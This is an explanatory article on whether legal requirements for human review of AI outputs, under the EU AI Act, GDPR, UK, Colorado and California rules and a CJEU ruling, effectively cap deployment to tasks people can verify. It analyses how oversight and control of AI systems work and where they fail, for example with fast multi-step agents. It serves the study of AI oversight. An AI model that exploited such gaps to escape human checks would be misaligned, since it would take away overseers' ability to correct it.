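# Legal Requirements for Human Review as Limits on AI Deployment

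## What does it mean for a law to require that people can check an AI's output?

Many laws require a person to examine what an automated system decides or recommends, either before the result takes effect or after someone contests it. These human-review requirements appear in European data protection law, the EU's AI Act of 2024, rules for online platforms and the professional duties of lawyers. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Schwemer and Koivisto, Verfassungsblog, 2025) traces the European rules to an assumption that having a human in the process makes machine operations safer and more legitimate. If a reviewer has to be able to tell a good output from a bad one, the law may in effect allow AI only for tasks that people can still check, even as AI systems grow more capable. That would be a de facto cap, meaning a limit that results from a rule's practical effect even though the rule does not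 mention capability.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a simple example of the difficulty. The Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to score benefit applications for the risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). When the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the civil servant received no information about why the score was high. The reviewer could look for mistakes in the application but had no way to reconstruct the score or tell whether it was too high.

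### Presence, override, understanding, verification

A law that calls for human review may be asking for any of four things:

- that a person be present and see or sign the result
- that the person can override it, with both the authority and a working means to do so
- that the person understands the system, including where it tends to fail
- that the person can verify the output, meaning judge whether this particular one is correct

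A reviewer may have formal authority to change an AI's output without being free to use that authority or able to judge the output's accuracy. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Poland's employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change a classification, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The system also presented its results in a way that made their accuracy hard to assess, so removing the managers' pressure would have solved only part of the problem.

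A person can understand how an AI system works without being able to check its output. A loan officer may know which facts a credit model uses and how often it errs, but still be unable to say whether a particular applicant will repay. The EDPS makes the related point that explanations can clarify how a system usually works without revealing when it has failed on an unusual case. Conversely, anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing how the computer solved it.

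Existing rules require different items on this list. The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, which begins to apply in December 2027, focuses on understanding and override. New York's model court rule on AI-assisted filings requires verification, but only on one narrow matter. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reports that signers must "independently ensure" that a filing contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Enforcement tends to fall back on checking for presence. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring a real ability to override, but observes that a regulator can see only that a firm assigned and trained someone.

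"Meaningful review" usually means review by someone with the authority, time, information and competence to reach a different result. This definition leaves open whether competence includes the ability to verify the output, and much of the dispute is about this question.

### One output or many

Verifying an output is different from validating the process that produced it. In output verification, a radiologist looks at one scan and decides whether the AI's reading of it is correct. In process validation, a hospital compares thousands of past readings with the results of later tests to calculate how often the system is wrong. Knowing that the system is right 98 times in 100 may be excellent evidence for using it, but does not identify which readings are wrong.

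Professional rules already give some weight to prior testing of a tool. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as Williams describes it, lets lawyers check a tool's output less when such testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams questions how far testing can justify less checking. In older machine-assisted document search, lawyers could measure what share of the relevant documents a tool found, because the collection was fixed. A generated brief is a single piece of writing, so lawyers can't measure its quality the same way. A tool that summarises short documents well may also fail when it drafts arguments from long ones.

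It also matters whether people review each case or monitor the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, where a designer tracks performance over many tasks and retrains the model if it drifts. It adds a compliance layer to enforce legal and contractual duties. Both real-time and systemic oversight can rely on either process validation or output verification. A clerk who approves every file because the tool did well in trials reviews each case but relies on process validation. An auditor who redoes a sample of fifty files by hand is using output verification to monitor the whole system.

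*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies a person's role by what would happen if they did nothing. If no decision could be made, the person is a gate, or "in the loop". If the system would carry on and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a switch, or "on the loop". The paper treats oversight as a form of the switch role in which the person is prepared and able to intervene, so someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. A person acting as a switch can intervene in real time, after the fact, or in advance by limiting what the system may do. For example, emergency braking in a car is too fast for a person to correct as it happens, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand.

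Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. Control is operational and happens before or during use, while oversight happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy. Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight often detects and remedies them, and any oversight meant to prevent harm must act through a control. They call the ability to detect failures the "sine qua non" of all oversight. They argue that a second reviewer can back up a fallible one, but that more review does not help when nobody has the understanding needed to find that type of failure.

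### The cap argument

From here it is a short way to the claim that human-review requirements limit what AI may do:

1. The law requires meaningful human review of an AI system's output.
2. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer can tell a right output from a wrong one.
3. For some uses of AI, no available reviewer can do this.
4. Those uses are therefore unlawful, however well the system performs.

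In this form the argument is a reconstruction. Several authors defend parts of it, but none of them puts all four steps together.

The nearest legal statement is in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, by Krzysztof Wojdyło of the law firm Wardyński & Partners. Wojdyło doubts that people can properly oversee a machine that exceeds their own intellectual abilities, and notes that critics of AI regulation often raise this point. The article also makes a similar argument about reversal. If Article 14 required that a person always be able to reverse an output, it would effectively ban systems whose outputs are irreversible. Wojdyło rejects that reading and prefers one in which someone must examine each case before an irreversible output takes effect, and be free not to use the system. For example, if software watches thousands of students in an exam and can expel them, a person must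 look at each incident before the expulsion. Wojdyło accepts that this will make some systems slower.

Support for the middle steps is easier to find. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, pointed out in 1983 that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the system's developers often do not understand. Tests or formal proofs can cover such changes, but watching them in real time is not meaningful. For AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 naively assumes overseers can follow the system's behaviour as it happens. *Global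 AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports a concern that oversight duties may be "fundamentally incompatible" with such agents. None of these works goes on to step 4. Manheim and Homewood, for instance, want deployers to make a case that their supervision suffices, but do not say that a use becomes illegal when deployers cannot make that case. Gaube and colleagues list as an open question what should be done when oversight is unachievable.

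Step 2 needs some care because no reviewer catches every mistake, whether a person or a machine made it. Manheim and Homewood suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a rough measure. If a reviewer sees every output, can correct any of them in time, and spots one error in five, the product is 1 × 0.2 × 1, so review removes 20% of the errors. If detection is zero, the product is zero, whatever authority the reviewer has. The detection rate alone can mislead, though, because someone who rejected half of all outputs by coin toss would catch half the errors but also reject half the correct results. Williams therefore pairs the rate at which reviewers catch wrong outputs with the rate at which they accept right ones. Words like "meaningful" and "effective" do not set a minimum for either rate.

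### Why checking can be easier than solving

Step 3 does not follow just because a system is better than people at a task. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged.

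Factoring works the same way. A person looking for the factors of 8,051 by hand might divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, reaching the answer at the 23rd prime number. Checking the answer only takes multiplying 83 by 97. Each extra digit in the number being factored makes the search roughly three times as long but the multiplication only slightly longer. For a task like this, a reviewer could lawfully approve the work of a machine far beyond human ability, even under the strictest reading of step 2.

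Other outputs cannot be checked this easily. For example, a model might give a loan applicant a 30% chance of default within five years. Nothing available on the day of the decision can confirm that figure. If the bank refuses the loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have defaulted. If it lends and the applicant repays, the figure may still have been right, since a 30% risk of default leaves a 70% chance of repayment. The bank can, however, test the model's record by checking whether about 300 of every 1,000 borrowers with that score default. For a probability, this kind of process validation may be the only check available. The problem is milder for a diagnosis that no later test can confirm. The diagnosis is either right or wrong, but a second doctor can only offer another opinion.

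Most professional work lies in between. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but can't tell from reading a brief that it leaves out the controlling case. Williams argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the research. This suggests that the cap could limit use of the tool well before checking becomes impossible, because the tool saves nothing once a proper check takes as much work as doing the job. Williams lists what a lawyer can then do: decline the task, give up the tool, split the task and use the tool only on the checkable parts, do all the work of verifying everything, or verify what is feasible and accept the remaining risk. Some of these choices may still expose the lawyer to liability.

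### Where the argument can fail

The legal requirement may be weaker than the one the argument relies on. Baum and Laux say that the wording of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires only that a person be present in the decision chain, which a perfunctory approval could satisfy. Wojdyło thinks that even the AI Act permits reviewing only selected results afterwards, such as those that people challenge, if the effects are reversible.

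Tools may also let people check more, which would shrink the set of uses in step 3. A second program might trace each claim to its source or break a long answer into short steps, and researchers working on scalable oversight are looking for methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. Wojdyło would allow such help only if it supports the overseer's awareness and does not replace it.

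Finally, the law may accept other evidence in place of a judgement on each output, as the bar association's opinion partly does. For AI agents, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people set bounds in advance, to complement oversight that reacts to what the system does. Somebody still has to check whether the bounds are adequate, but that may be feasible when following every action is not.

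### What kind of rule it is

How much follows from step 3 also depends on the legal form of the requirement.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Effect if nobody can verify the output |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Requires human review of the output | The use is unlawful, if review has to include verification |
| Prohibition | Bans a use outright, or bans it without real human involvement | An outright ban applies anyway; a ban on full automation works much like a mandate |
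| Threshold rule | Attaches heavier duties when real human review is missing | The use stays lawful but costs more |
| Right to review on request | Lets an affected person ask for human review | Automation continues, and the reviewer may be unable to settle the dispute |

The AI Act's special rule for remote biometric identification is a mandate that requires two people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk contain something close to a threshold rule. Bauer reports that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot actually overturn the output.

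Review on request is the weakest basis for a cap. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, qualified staff must take part in handling user complaints about a platform's decision to remove content. Schwemer and Koivisto note that this implies everything before the complaint may be automatic. The GDPR mixes several of these forms. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, but allows exceptions. If an exception rests on a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person has a right to human intervention. If it rests on EU or national law, Article 22 requires only that that law lay down suitable safeguards.

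## What do current laws ask the human reviewer to do?

Only one provision in the main AI and data protection laws of the EU, the UK, Colorado and California clearly requires people to verify each output before anyone acts on it. That provision, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out one face in a crowd. The other provisions mostly require that the reviewer be able to override the output, understand it, or both. Several don't require human review, but impose extra duties when a machine decides without it.

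### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. Its first paragraph requires the provider, the company that builds the system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A provider can meet this duty before anyone has looked at the system's output.

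Paragraph 4 is the closest thing in the Act to a job description for the overseer. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it:

- to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt
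- to interpret the output correctly
- to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- to intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Monitoring the system, staying alert to automation bias and interpreting outputs all belong to the level of understanding. Rejecting an output and stopping the system are forms of override. Nothing on the list is verification, although "correctly interpret" can look like it. A loan officer can correctly interpret a 30% risk of default without knowing whether the applicant will repay. Detecting anomalies is closer to verification, because an absurd output is an anomaly, but many wrong outputs look ordinary.

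The Act deals with accuracy mainly through testing, which is a form of process validation. Under Article 15, providers must design high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 14(2) fits this approach because it directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. On this reading, the overseer watches for remaining problems in a system the provider has already tested, rather than inspecting every result.

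The list is weaker still because the overseer must have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A stop button makes sense for a machine on a factory floor but adds little to software that scores one CV at a time, where ignoring the score has the same effect. A provider might go further and argue that it isn't appropriate to demand case-by-case interpretation of outputs that nobody can interpret. The wording also supports the reply that proportionality can raise the standard. Paragraph 3 ties oversight to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so a riskier or more autonomous system should have more oversight.

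Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act does not define competence as the ability to catch wrong outputs. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which could indirectly require verification because Article 14(3) lets a provider rely on oversight measures that the deployer carries out. For example, if the instructions for a benefits system include redoing the calculation by hand before each refusal, the deployer must verify those outputs because the provider chose that safeguard.

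*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls Article 14 naive about AI agents, and the article's wording partly supports that criticism. An overseer who must monitor the system's operation and be able to stop it has to know when something is going wrong. If an agent takes several thousand steps in an hour, a working stop button may be of little use because nobody can follow the steps quickly enough to know when to press it. The objection is weaker against the rest of the article. The duty to "duly monitor" a system need not mean watching every step, and paragraph 3 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system. A spending limit or a compulsory pause before an irreversible action could count as such a measure. Somebody would still have to judge whether those limits were good enough, which is a different task from following the agent in real time.

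### Two people and one face

Article 14(5) is much stricter about remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned supporters, two staff members must each confirm the match before the guards turn the visitor away. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the system to log the two verifications automatically, so the rule need not create much paperwork.

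People can check the AI's work here far more easily than they could do it themselves. Searching 50,000 faces for one banned supporter would take a person days, while comparing two photographs takes seconds. People do get such comparisons wrong, but they can make them. Legislators therefore imposed the strictest form of review on a use where it would do little to limit deployment. The provision shows that they required verification explicitly when they wanted it, which makes it harder to read the same duty into the looser wording of paragraph 4.

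The requirement for two separate verifications does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a mistaken match in these areas can do serious harm. A weaker safeguard remains for some police work. Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded footage may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They need another basis for it, such as a witness, a phone record or an officer's own comparison of the images.

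### Can a reviewer take a system out of the high-risk class?

A firm might hope to avoid these duties by making its system merely advisory. Article 6(3) of the Act does provide a way out for systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
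- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares the ground for an assessment

Recital 53 gives the example of a tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. Here the software reviews the teacher's completed marking, unlike in cases where a clerk reviews the software's recommendation.

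A listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. The exemption therefore doesn't apply to most software that ranks job applicants, however carefully a recruiter reviews the ranking.

For the remaining systems, Bauer reports that under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, adding a reviewer who can't actually overturn the output does not take the system out of the class. Adding a reviewer who can overturn it doesn't necessarily do so either. A recruiter may take a score seriously and sometimes reject it, but the score still influences the outcome.

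None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from 2026, moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The amendments postponed Article 14 without changing its wording.

### What "solely" means in data protection law

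Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the refusal of an online loan application.

Because of the word "solely", Article 22 does not apply if a person genuinely takes part in the decision. Baum and Laux point out that the wording, read literally, requires only that someone be present in the decision chain. Regulators require more. Guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the former group of EU data protection regulators, call for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The current European Data Protection Board has endorsed these guidelines. In effect, the reviewer must be able to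 override the decision and have some understanding of it. The EU's Court of Justice has also read "decision" broadly enough to cover some scores that another firm then acts on.

A reviewer who has authority but no way of judging the output is a difficult case under this guidance. If competence to change a decision includes some ability to recognise a bad decision, a reviewer who lacks that ability doesn't count, and the decision is solely automated. The firm then needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

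A bank can often rely on the contract or consent exception. An employer has more difficulty because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse consent. A public authority will usually need legislation. The GDPR can therefore come close to capping deployment where no exception fits. Where one fits, the firm may use the system even if nobody can check its outputs. If the firm relies on contract or consent, the person affected can request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The text of Article 22 does not require the person who intervenes to be able to verify the original output.

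The UK has moved further from prohibiting solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Article 22A makes the regulators' interpretation a statutory test. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, which makes a reviewer's contribution harder to establish when the decision is based mostly on a score.

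Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. For most personal data, a firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. Article 22C requires it to tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, and allow them to contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, ethnic origin and religious belief. A British lender with a credit model that reviewers can't check therefore has a fairly clear lawful route, which is to accept that the decision is fully automated and offer review afterwards.

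The UK regulator's guidance on AI would require more of the reviewer than the statutory phrase alone. Reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, consider the available input data and take account of additional factors, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. This is a demanding standard for understanding and override, but it describes how a person should weigh a recommendation and sets no minimum for how often they must recognise a wrong one. Article 22D adds some uncertainty because it lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future government could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

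### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Colorado's statute describes the reviewer's job in more detail. The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The Act replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect, and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

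Exemptions narrow the list. Most of the Act does not apply to hospitals, clinics and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. Medical devices supervised by the US Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. The new review standard therefore matters most for employers, landlords, lenders and schools.

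Under the Act, meaningful human review requires a designated person with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and "not default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The developer does not have to disclose its source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

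Colorado's requirement that the reviewer look at the evidence goes further than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that an overseer be able to act. But the Colorado reviewer is still making the decision again rather than verifying the software's output. Suppose a landlord's software predicts that a tenant will stop paying rent, and the reviewer reads the tenant's payment records, disagrees and renews the lease. That review satisfies Colorado's definition whether or not the prediction was right. Nobody has to show that the reviewer predicts missed rent better than the software does.

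A deployer must provide this review only after an adverse outcome, only if the affected person requests it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, from August 2026, listed seven factors for judging what is commercially reasonable, including how much harm the decision does, whether it is reversible, the review's cost and technical feasibility, and whether qualified reviewers are available. The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that review was not commercially reasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, unless review was impossible or could not change the outcome.

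These factors would have the opposite effect of a cap. If nobody is qualified to review a system's outputs, the deployer has a better argument that it does not owe a review. The duty to provide one may therefore weaken as outputs become harder to check, while the use remains lawful. The presumption for housing and other basic needs would limit this effect, but an employer or a credit card company could benefit from the weaker duty.

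### How the August draft handled a suspect output

The August draft also contained worked examples of what a reviewer might do, all based on the draft's idea that a review is meaningful if it could change the outcome. The Attorney General later revised and renumbered the rules, so the examples are best read as evidence of how the office understood the statute.

In one example, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease after its software predicts that the tenant will not pay. The tenant finds that the data include rental violations that an investigation had cleared them of. Running the software again would not help because the software lacks the investigation's result, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence directly. This check is fairly easy because the error is in a record that a person can read.

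In a second, harder version of the example, all the data are correct and the tenant has paid in full and on time with no violations, but the software still predicts that they won't pay. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and has the system audited. If the audit finds a fault, the company can correct the system and run the decision again. If the company can't correct it, the reviewer must set the output aside and decide from the tenant's own evidence, while the company continues to use ADMT for other cases. The draft did not address the possibility that the software had found a real pattern that no person could see.

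The third example requires much less of the reviewer. A shop refuses a customer its store credit card at the checkout, and the customer requests a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and does not have to review the evidence any further. This review checks whether the software applied its rule, but not whether the customer would have been a good borrower. It is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence.

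Other parts of the draft protected the reviewer's independence. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Upper management could not steer the result, and the employer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Rules like these would have addressed the pressure managers put on advisers in the Polish employment service, but not the difficulty of assessing the system's results. The draft also barred ADMT from assisting in the review.

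The closest thing to a cap in the draft was a duty to explain. A deployer would break the disclosure rule if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the system's influence on an adverse decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a briefing from an employment law firm, warned employers that not knowing the reasons would not excuse them. Employers therefore could not use a hiring tool to reject candidates in Colorado if neither they nor the vendor could explain its reasons, even if it chose well. This duty tests whether an employer understands the tool, but an employer may be able to explain exactly why a tool gave someone a low score and still not know whether the person would have been good at the job.

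### The presumption of material influence

The Colorado Act applies only if the ADMT's output materially influences a decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Employers might therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover them because their recruiters make up their own minds and the score changes nothing. The rules that the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026 make this argument harder to make.

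Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if the system produces an output such as a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. A recruiter who has seen the score is presumed to have used it. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

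- they independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- they had the authority and subject-matter expertise to conduct their own review
- the employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output

Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. If a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score, the presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager just hires the first name on a ranked list, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

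The list fairly describes what rubber-stamping lacks, but it includes no test of whether the manager could tell a good score from a bad one. The safest way to satisfy it is to assess the candidates as if there were no score. That may be good for candidates, but it removes much of the reason for buying the software, as with the legal research tools that Williams discusses. Staney writes that firms bought these tools to get through applications faster, and that Colorado now treats that speed as evidence.

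In the text that Staney quotes, a manager's decision against the tool's output helps the employer. But if the tool is very accurate and a careful manager reaches the same answer nearly every time, the employer will have few such decisions to show. A manager who agrees with the tool can still rely on the other kinds of evidence. An October draft had gone further by making consistency with the output part of the trigger. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this penalised accuracy.

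The Attorney General had earlier published two versions of the presumption for comment. The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) suggested that current workflows would more easily satisfy the second, and so fall outside the Act. Crenshaw reports that the October draft followed the second version. The adopted presumption therefore comes from the milder proposal, though it still requires more of the reviewer than signing a form.

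What an employer gains by rebutting the presumption is freedom from the rest of the Act. The tool is no longer covered for that decision, so the employer owes no notice, explanation or later review under it. This makes the provision a threshold rule. An employer that can't show real human review may continue to use the tool, but must comply with the following timetable, as Staney sets it out:

- send a rejected candidate a disclosure within 30 days
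- answer a request for more information within 15 days
- confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45

A candidate who requests review on the day the disclosure arrives could still get no answer until 75 days after the rejection, when the employer may well have hired someone else.

Enforcement is in some doubt. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, a firm normally has 60 days to correct a violation if the Attorney General considers correction possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

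A lawsuit has also delayed enforcement. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the state had suspended enforcement after the AI company xAI sued in April 2026. On 3 December, Staney described a court order that keeps enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and noted that the adopted rules were not yet final. Mills and Staney both treat the hold as covering the new Act, although xAI sued over the 2024 law that the Act replaced. The Act still takes effect on 1 January 2027, so firms may have legal duties before anyone can enforce them.

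### California's narrower trigger

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) are part of the state's consumer privacy law. They received final approval in September 2025 (PYMNTS, *California Gives Final Approval to New Regs*, 2025), and firms must comply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them with Colorado's rules in *A view from DC*.

A system counts as ADMT in California only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that human involvement has three requirements. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on what they find.

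Of the four levels, this requires understanding and override, with a duty to do some analysis. A business that meets all three parts is outside the ADMT rules. One that doesn't may still automate the decision, but it must give notice in advance, disclose information on request, and generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules apply only to businesses that have roughly $28 million or more in annual revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing personal information, so many smaller firms are exempt.

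One of California's exceptions is especially relevant to outputs that people can't check. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the system only to assess applicants' ability to perform for an admission or hiring decision, and the system works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The business would presumably show this from the system's results over many applicants. California thus accepts a form of process validation in place of human review of the individual case. The EU laws don't directly allow this substitution.

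SB 947, a 2026 California bill, would require a person to corroborate the system's output, a stronger verb than the regulations use. Corroborating means finding independent support, which is close to verification. How restrictive this is depends on the output. If software reports that a worker missed six shifts, a manager can check the rota and the door records. If it predicts that the worker will leave within a year, other evidence may make the prediction more or less plausible but can't confirm it. A strict reading of the bill would rule out relying on such predictions, while a loose one would accept any supporting evidence.

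These laws differ in how they treat a hiring manager who studies an AI ranking, interviews every candidate, understands the tool's limits and is free to reject its advice. In California, the ranking tool is probably not ADMT at all. Colorado presumes that the ranking mattered until the employer produces evidence of the manager's work. Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, the manager's involvement probably keeps the decision from being solely automated. Under the EU AI Act, the tool remains high-risk whatever the manager does, because it profiles the candidates. None of these laws requires the manager to establish that the ranking is correct.

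| Law | Trigger | What the reviewer must do | Date | Must someone verify each output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14(1)–(4) and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Understand its limits, interpret outputs, and be able to reject them or stop the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification | Two people separately verify and confirm the match before anyone acts on it | 2 December 2027 | Yes, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum |
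| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Have real influence, if the decision is to fall outside the rule; intervene on request under the contract and consent exceptions | May 2018 | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Be meaningfully involved, if the decision is to fall outside the rule; otherwise intervene on request | February 2026 | No |
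| Colorado, presumption of material influence | Deployer sees a score, ranking or similar output about a person | To rebut it, independently analyse substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise | 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold | No |
| Colorado, review on request | Adverse outcome that ADMT materially influenced | Consider primary evidence, not default to the output, and be able to override the decision, where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold | No |
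| California ADMT regulations | Significant decision without human involvement | To stay outside the rules, interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | 1 January 2027 | No |

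## Have courts stopped systems because nobody could check them?

Courts have restricted several automated systems partly because nobody could check or explain the results, but none of the main rulings limits how capable a system may be. The judges objected to secrecy, opacity, software that rewrites its own rules, and human review that existed only on paper.

A cap on opacity bars a system because people can't find out why it produced a result. It differs from a cap on capability, which would bar a system because it performs a task too well for any available reviewer to judge its work. A simple formula that its owner keeps secret would breach a cap on opacity even if it performed badly. A far more capable system would comply if it set out its reasoning in steps people could follow.

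### Airline passengers and self-learning software

The judgment closest to a true cap on deployment is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case came from Belgium and challenged the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, which requires airlines to send booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a passenger information unit in the country concerned. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people, or with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A member of staff must review each hit before the unit passes anything to the police.

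In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected at least five out of every six people the software had identified. This figure measures how often reviewers disagreed with the software, not how many people they cleared by mistake. The CJEU did not strike the system down over its error rate. It held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

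The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The CJEU concluded that this word excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court added that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had picked someone out. Using such a program could make the individual review redundant and deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court, particularly if they suspected discrimination.

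Suppose a fixed criterion flags passengers who book a long, indirect route at the last minute and carry no luggage. A reviewer can see that a booking fits this pattern and look for an innocent explanation. If a model outputs only a risk score of 0.93, the reviewer doesn't know what suspicion to test. They could still assess the booking from scratch, but that wouldn't be a check of the model's result.

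The judgment is therefore an example of a court excluding a technology partly because people might be unable to review its results. The required review is modest, though. Staff must decide whether there is reasonable suspicion and whether the processing discriminated, but they don't have to establish that a passenger is a smuggler.

It is less clear which systems the CJEU excluded. Developers often train and test a model, then leave it unchanged until the next release. On a narrow reading, the ban does not cover such a model because it does not modify itself in use. But the CJEU's concern about opacity applies equally to an unchanging model whose hits nobody can explain. The judgment also uses the term "machine learning" for self-learning systems without distinguishing the two. A commentary, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, places the passage on opacity alongside the court's demand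 for clear and precise review criteria. A broader reading of the ban, which would include opaque models that do not change in use, fits that demand better.

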